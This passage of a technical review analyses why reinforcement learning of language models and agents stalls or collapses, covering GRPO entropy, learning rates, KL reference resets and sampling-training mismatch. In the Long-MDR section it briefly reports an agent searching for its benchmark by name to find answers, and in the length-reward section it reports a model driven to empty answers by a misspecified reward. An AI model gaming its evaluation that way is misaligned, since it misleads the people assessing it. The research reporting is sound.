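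In this study, increasing the number of environments alone from 2,048 to 4,096 hardly helped when the total amount of experience stayed fixed. This need not contradict the million-environment result, because a smaller policy step size helps mainly in runs long enough for the larger one to stall. The changes to the critic still helped substantially with only 128 environments. Obando-Ceron and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and they do not claim that growing weights or falling feature rank caused the decline.

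The two explanations may also overlap. PPO's advantage estimates depend on the critic, so a critic that ranks situations badly adds errors to every policy update. More data cannot average these errors away if the critic makes the same mistake throughout the batch. A better critic could therefore improve the outer loop's updates even if the policy network was never damaged. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) likewise linked the benefits of larger PPO datasets to both plasticity and stable optimisation.

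Changing the settings of a default Kinetix agent after it stalls would help distinguish oversized updates from lasting damage. One copy would get a stronger pull towards earlier policies, another would get the changes to the critic, and a third would continue unchanged. If the first copy quickly matched an agent trained with the stronger pull from the start, lasting damage would be unlikely. If it recovered only partly, and the critic changes brought further gains, both problems would probably be present.

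### Adjusting the batch during training

If the best amount of data per update grows during training, no fixed batch size suits the whole run. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the batch size automatically in a value-based agent for Atari games. The method counts how many of 2,048 recent states have had a change in preferred action. When many have changed, it collects short stretches of experience and updates often. As the policy settles, it collects longer stretches. This improved performance, and the best results combined large batches with large networks.

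Park's rule could fail on the kind of plateau that Beukman and colleagues describe. A policy that moves back and forth around a good solution keeps changing its preferred actions, so the rule would keep the batch small when the agent needs more data. A rule that also tracked return could enlarge the batch when the policy was changing but no longer improving.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bouftini and Benzaouia, 2026) attributes PPO's instability to several settings that jointly determine how far each update moves the policy, which makes it hard to tune any of them alone. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes 74 runs that trained language models on mathematics. Runs with several gradient steps per batch collapsed or diverged within 200 steps in the examples shown, while runs with a single step stayed stable. With only one step, the new and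 old policies are still identical when the algorithm computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. The paper attributes the stability to small steps averaged over many answers. However, the runs also differed in their starting models, rewards and limits on answer length, so the number of gradient steps was not the only possible cause.

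## Language models after long reinforcement learning: falling entropy and other causes

Language models can also stop improving or collapse during long reinforcement learning. Researchers often blame falling policy entropy, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time learns little from further attempts. Low entropy can explain a plateau, but it explains a sudden drop in accuracy less well. Such a drop can also come from oversized updates, a badly chosen reward or small numerical differences between programs.

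### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

For a language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word) and an episode is a complete answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that needs no value network. The model writes G answers to the same problem, and a program scores them, typically 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Every token in answer i then receives the advantage

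$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

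If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains both correct and wrong answers is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

Suppose a model solves every training problem with probability 0.3. With eight answers per group, 94% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Then suppose its answers become nearly deterministic, so that it solves 30% of the problems with probability 0.99 and the rest with probability 0.01. Its average score is still about 0.3, but only 7.7% of groups contain both kinds of answer. The model now learns almost nothing from the problems it fails, because it rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce.

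Low entropy also weakens the signal from mixed groups, as it does for any softmax policy that is almost certain. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_v$ and the advantage is 1 or −1, the average squared gradient with respect to the softmax inputs is

$$1-\sum_v p_v^2\ \le\ -\sum_v p_v\log p_v,$$

and the right-hand side is the policy entropy at that token. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) likewise describes entropy as a limit on the size of the policy gradient.

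Like lost plasticity, these effects should lead to a plateau, not a collapse. Mixed groups can also become rarer because the model has mastered most of the problems, so experimenters should count them separately for the problems it still fails.

### Does more entropy restart learning?

The timing in some runs fits the starvation account. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's entropy had mostly run out after about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off around then. With a plain entropy bonus, entropy fluctuated wildly and the score also levelled off. A method that adjusted its entropy control during training kept entropy stable, and its score continued to rise. The comparison suggests that entropy mattered, but the adjustment began before the point where GRPO levelled off, so the result doesn't show that restoring entropy can make a stalled model improve again.

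Raising entropy does not always help. In *Long Live The Balance*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and found that entropy and the share of mixed groups fell while accuracy gains slowed. They tried an entropy bonus and "clip-higher", which raises PPO's upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Both kept entropy higher, but the share of mixed groups still fell and accuracy did not improve. A model can vary its wording without trying a different solution, and a policy with a dead last layer can also have high entropy.

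They also checked whether the model was more confident in reasoning steps that made a correct answer more likely. It was at first, but under GRPO the relationship soon nearly disappeared. Making the model's choices more random would not restore it, because the model also needs to favour the steps that lead to correct answers.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports a similar stall. Clip-higher prevented entropy from collapsing, but performance still levelled off. Between steps 80 and 200, the model replaced words such as "wait" and "perhaps" with rigid templates built around "so" and "let". The paper associates this change with excessively high entropy, so reasoning can become less varied even as entropy rises.

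Researchers also disagree about whether better performance requires lower entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control* describes earlier work that found a negative exponential relationship, in which performance rises predictably as entropy falls. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between them depended heavily on the task. It traced the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, because reinforcing a correct answer raises the probability of tokens the model already tends to choose. The researchers therefore changed the weight of positive-advantage tokens in the loss to control entropy. This work identifies which updates reduce entropy, but not whether lower entropy stops a model from improving.

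### A research agent resumed from step 20

A stronger test is to take a saved model from before the fall in entropy and change how it trains. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* with a 9-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images by searching the web, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls per question. They trained it with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. As in GRPO, a group whose answers all receive the same reward gives no training signal.

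After step 20, entropy fell sharply while reward and validation accuracy stopped improving. Tai and colleagues call a fall in entropy premature collapse only when reward and validation accuracy also stop improving, because entropy should also fall when a model becomes confident for good reasons. They restored the weights and optimiser state from step 20, raised the coefficient of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Entropy eventually recovered, and validation accuracy rose above that of the original run.

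The two continuations started with the same weights and optimiser state, so neither a parameter trap nor stale running averages at step 20 can explain why only one improved. The result also shows that the original plateau was below what the model could reach. The new run began before the model's entropy had collapsed, so it does not show whether the model could have recovered afterwards.

It also does not show that entropy was responsible, because two settings changed at once and no ablation separates them. The lower learning rate alone might have prevented the collapse, since smaller updates also slow the loss of entropy. The resumed model moved away from its reference model more slowly, and either change could have caused that. There was only one run of each kind, so chance may also have contributed.

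The size of the improvement is also uncertain. At step 25, the resumed agent scored 42.3% on the validation benchmark with a limit of 75 tool rounds. It scored 35.7% in the main results, which allowed 50 rounds. Part of the rise on the validation curve may therefore come from the higher limit.

Higher training reward may not always mean that the agent does better research either. In one published training episode, the agent searched for a benchmark by name and opened its pages to look for the answer. Tai and colleagues blocked such pages in the formal evaluation.

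An experimenter could separate the effects of the two changes by resuming from step 20 with only the stronger entropy bonus, only the lower learning rate, both, or neither. Collecting data took about 25 minutes per step in this part of training, so three five-step runs for each of the four conditions would need about 25 hours, plus the time for updates.

### Collapse in runs of 500 steps

In September 2026, Jiang, Feng and colleagues compared GRPO with methods that add guidance from a teacher (*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*). In their basic hybrid method, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that also sees the correct solution. The teacher's probabilities for each token provide a training signal alongside the reward for the final answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They counted a run as collapsed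 once its reward stayed below 0.05 for ten consecutive steps.

| Method | Reward, steps 1–100 | Reward, steps 401–500 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO (learns from its own answers to a revised prompt) | 0.306 | 0.000 | Step 50 |
| Hybrid of reward and teacher | 0.859 | 0.001 | Step 221 |
| Hybrid with balanced gradient sizes | 0.877 | 0.000 | Step 358 |
| RLSD (teacher only scales the updates) | 0.855 | 0.005 | Step 362 |
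| GRPO | 0.840 | 0.075 | Step 412 |
| M3-Select | 0.846 | 0.810 | None |

Jiang, Feng and colleagues attribute the hybrid's instability to conflict between its reward and teacher signals. The reward gradient was thousands of times larger than the teacher's, and the two pulled in opposite directions at about 40% of tokens. Their method, M3-Select, ignores the teacher's signal at those tokens. They acknowledge in their appendix that this conflict can't explain the collapse of GRPO, which has no teacher. M3-Select also rescales the signals and controls the size of each update, so its stability may not come only from removing conflicts.

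GRPO's average reward stayed at 0.80 or higher in each block of 100 steps up to step 400, then fell almost to zero, averaging 0.003 over the last 50 steps. If every problem had that chance of success, only about 2.4% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer. The lack of groups with both correct and incorrect answers can therefore explain why the model did not recover, but something else must have caused the fall. None of the methods in the comparison changed entropy alone, so we cannot tell from these runs whether low entropy contributed.

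The learning rate is a plausible cause, though the evidence comes from a different model and method. Of the runs that trained Llama-3.2-1B with M3-Soft, a gentler version of M3-Select, two of three collapsed at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and neither of two did at a lower rate. If the rate made no difference, both collapses would still fall among the three higher-rate runs 30% of the time. The paper reports no 500-step run of Qwen3-1.7B at a lower rate.

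At the same learning rate, GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B also collapsed on MATH, a harder set of problems, but on two other datasets its reward was still 0.900 and 0.773 after 500 steps. The learning rate and number of steps are therefore not enough to cause a collapse; the task must also contribute. Repeating the GSM8K run from a checkpoint at about step 380, with only the learning rate changed, would show whether that rate was necessary for the collapse.

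### A reward that improves while accuracy collapses

A model can also get worse because its reward favours the wrong behaviour. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, used GRPO to shorten models' answers with two rewards that did not depend on whether the answers were correct. The first was $-T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the length of the answer and $T_{\max}$ the maximum length. The second was minus the total entropy of the answer's tokens, which penalises both length and uncertainty.

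Shorter answers helped at first. Initially, 98.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of competition problems hit the limit of about 4,000 tokens before finishing. With the length reward, this share fell to 47.1% and accuracy rose from 1.25% to 42.9%. But an empty answer scores highest under this reward, and continued training moved the model towards giving empty answers.

The table shows a longer run with a smaller model and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The rewards come from applying the formula to the average lengths, using a limit of 16,384 tokens.

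| Step | Average length in tokens | Length reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,310 | −0.69 | 25.3% |
| 65 | 8,015 | −0.49 | 25.5% |
| 85 | 4,195 | −0.26 | 18.0% |
| 90 | 954 | −0.06 | 8.3% |
| 120 | 5 | Almost 0 | 0% |

This policy's training reward never declined. GRPO also kept pushing the model towards shorter answers. It divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards, so two answers of 4 and 5 tokens get practically the same advantages as two of 4,000 and 5,000. The model therefore still had a learning signal, and the optimiser followed it.

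In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the length rewards among the answers in each batch, so that short answers no longer earned more. Accuracy still rose temporarily and then collapsed, so some of the change may come from the update procedure rather than the reward. One possible cause was the way the loss averaged over tokens, which gave each token in a short answer more weight. But when they weighted all tokens equally and restored the real rewards, Qwen3-8B still reached 38.75% at step 165 and fell to zero by step 180.

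They also looked for signs of collapse in the entropy of the answers. They grouped tokens by how their entropy changed during training and described each answer by the average entropy of its tokens in each group. They then measured the smallest convex region that contained all the answers so far. In most runs this region grew suddenly as accuracy fell, and in the others it did so afterwards, so the growth gave no early warning.

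That timing makes sense because the region expands when answers differ from all earlier ones, and a collapsing model produces many such answers. At the peak of the expansion, a median of 47.1% of answers lay outside the previous region. Researchers also evaluated the models only every five steps and formed the token groups from the whole run, including the period after the collapse. The measure therefore describes a collapse after it has happened and cannot establish its cause.

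### Resetting the reference policy

Many GRPO runs include a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective is then the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. For a single problem, the ideal policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the penalty limits growth in the odds of a correct answer to a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.5 and a reference that succeeds 10% of the time, the best success rate is 45%. Resetting the reference to that improved policy raises the limit to 86%, and a second reset raises it to 98%. A plateau can therefore come from the objective itself, even with good data and a network that can still learn.

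This limit matters much less when β is small. At β = 0.01 the odds could grow by a factor of $e^{100}$. But the penalty can still make the model worse when nearly every group has equal rewards, because it then supplies most of the remaining gradient and pulls the model back towards its weaker reference.

Resetting the reference is a clean test of this explanation because it removes only the pull towards the old reference and leaves the model's weights and behaviour unchanged. If learning resumes at once, that pull was probably holding the model back. The experimenter should keep the optimiser state, since clearing it at the same time would introduce another possible cause. A reset also risks letting the model drift further from its original behaviour, and a reference taken after a collapse would hold the model near the damaged policy.

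The penalty cannot explain the collapses in the length experiments, because Zhang and colleagues left it out. The GRPO objective that Jiang, Feng and colleagues give does not include it either.

### When sampling and training software disagree

Large training systems typically use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token because they carry out the arithmetic differently. The second program then computes gradients from answers that it would have generated less often.

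The appendix of *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that one or a few tokens in an answer can trigger a collapse. A token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and only 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens' probabilities differ by about 0.001 between the two. Such a token appears in the data at least 40 times as often as the trainer's policy would produce it. As these mismatches became more common, entropy and gradient size rose sharply, so this kind of collapse looks different from one that begins with falling entropy. Some remedies delayed the rise by only a few steps, whereas strict filtering kept the faulty data out of training. The success of filtering suggests that these tokens were part of the cause, although filtering also changes which answers the model learns from.

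*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes with the optimisation rather than being constant noise. It proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals until the rate reaches a minimum. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of the mismatch. Numerical differences between the programs stay roughly constant during training, while staleness arises when the trainer updates the weights after the model has generated its answers. The paper cites experiments with staleness alone, in which the collapse of GRPO scaled with the staleness multiplied by the learning rate.

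The two accounts may be compatible. A lower learning rate reduces the effect of staleness, because the policy changes less between sampling and training, even if the numerical differences remain. But it would also help a model whose policy step size was too large for its data. Recovery after a cut in the learning rate therefore does not show that mismatch was the cause.

Removing the mismatch while keeping the learning rate unchanged would be more informative. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a reference without mismatch for comparison. An experimenter could resume training in two branches from a point shortly before the collapse, one with the usual software and one in which sampling and training assign identical probabilities. If only the usual branch collapsed in repeated runs, the mismatch would be a necessary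 part of the cause. If both collapsed, the experimenter could rule it out as the main cause and test the learning rate next.
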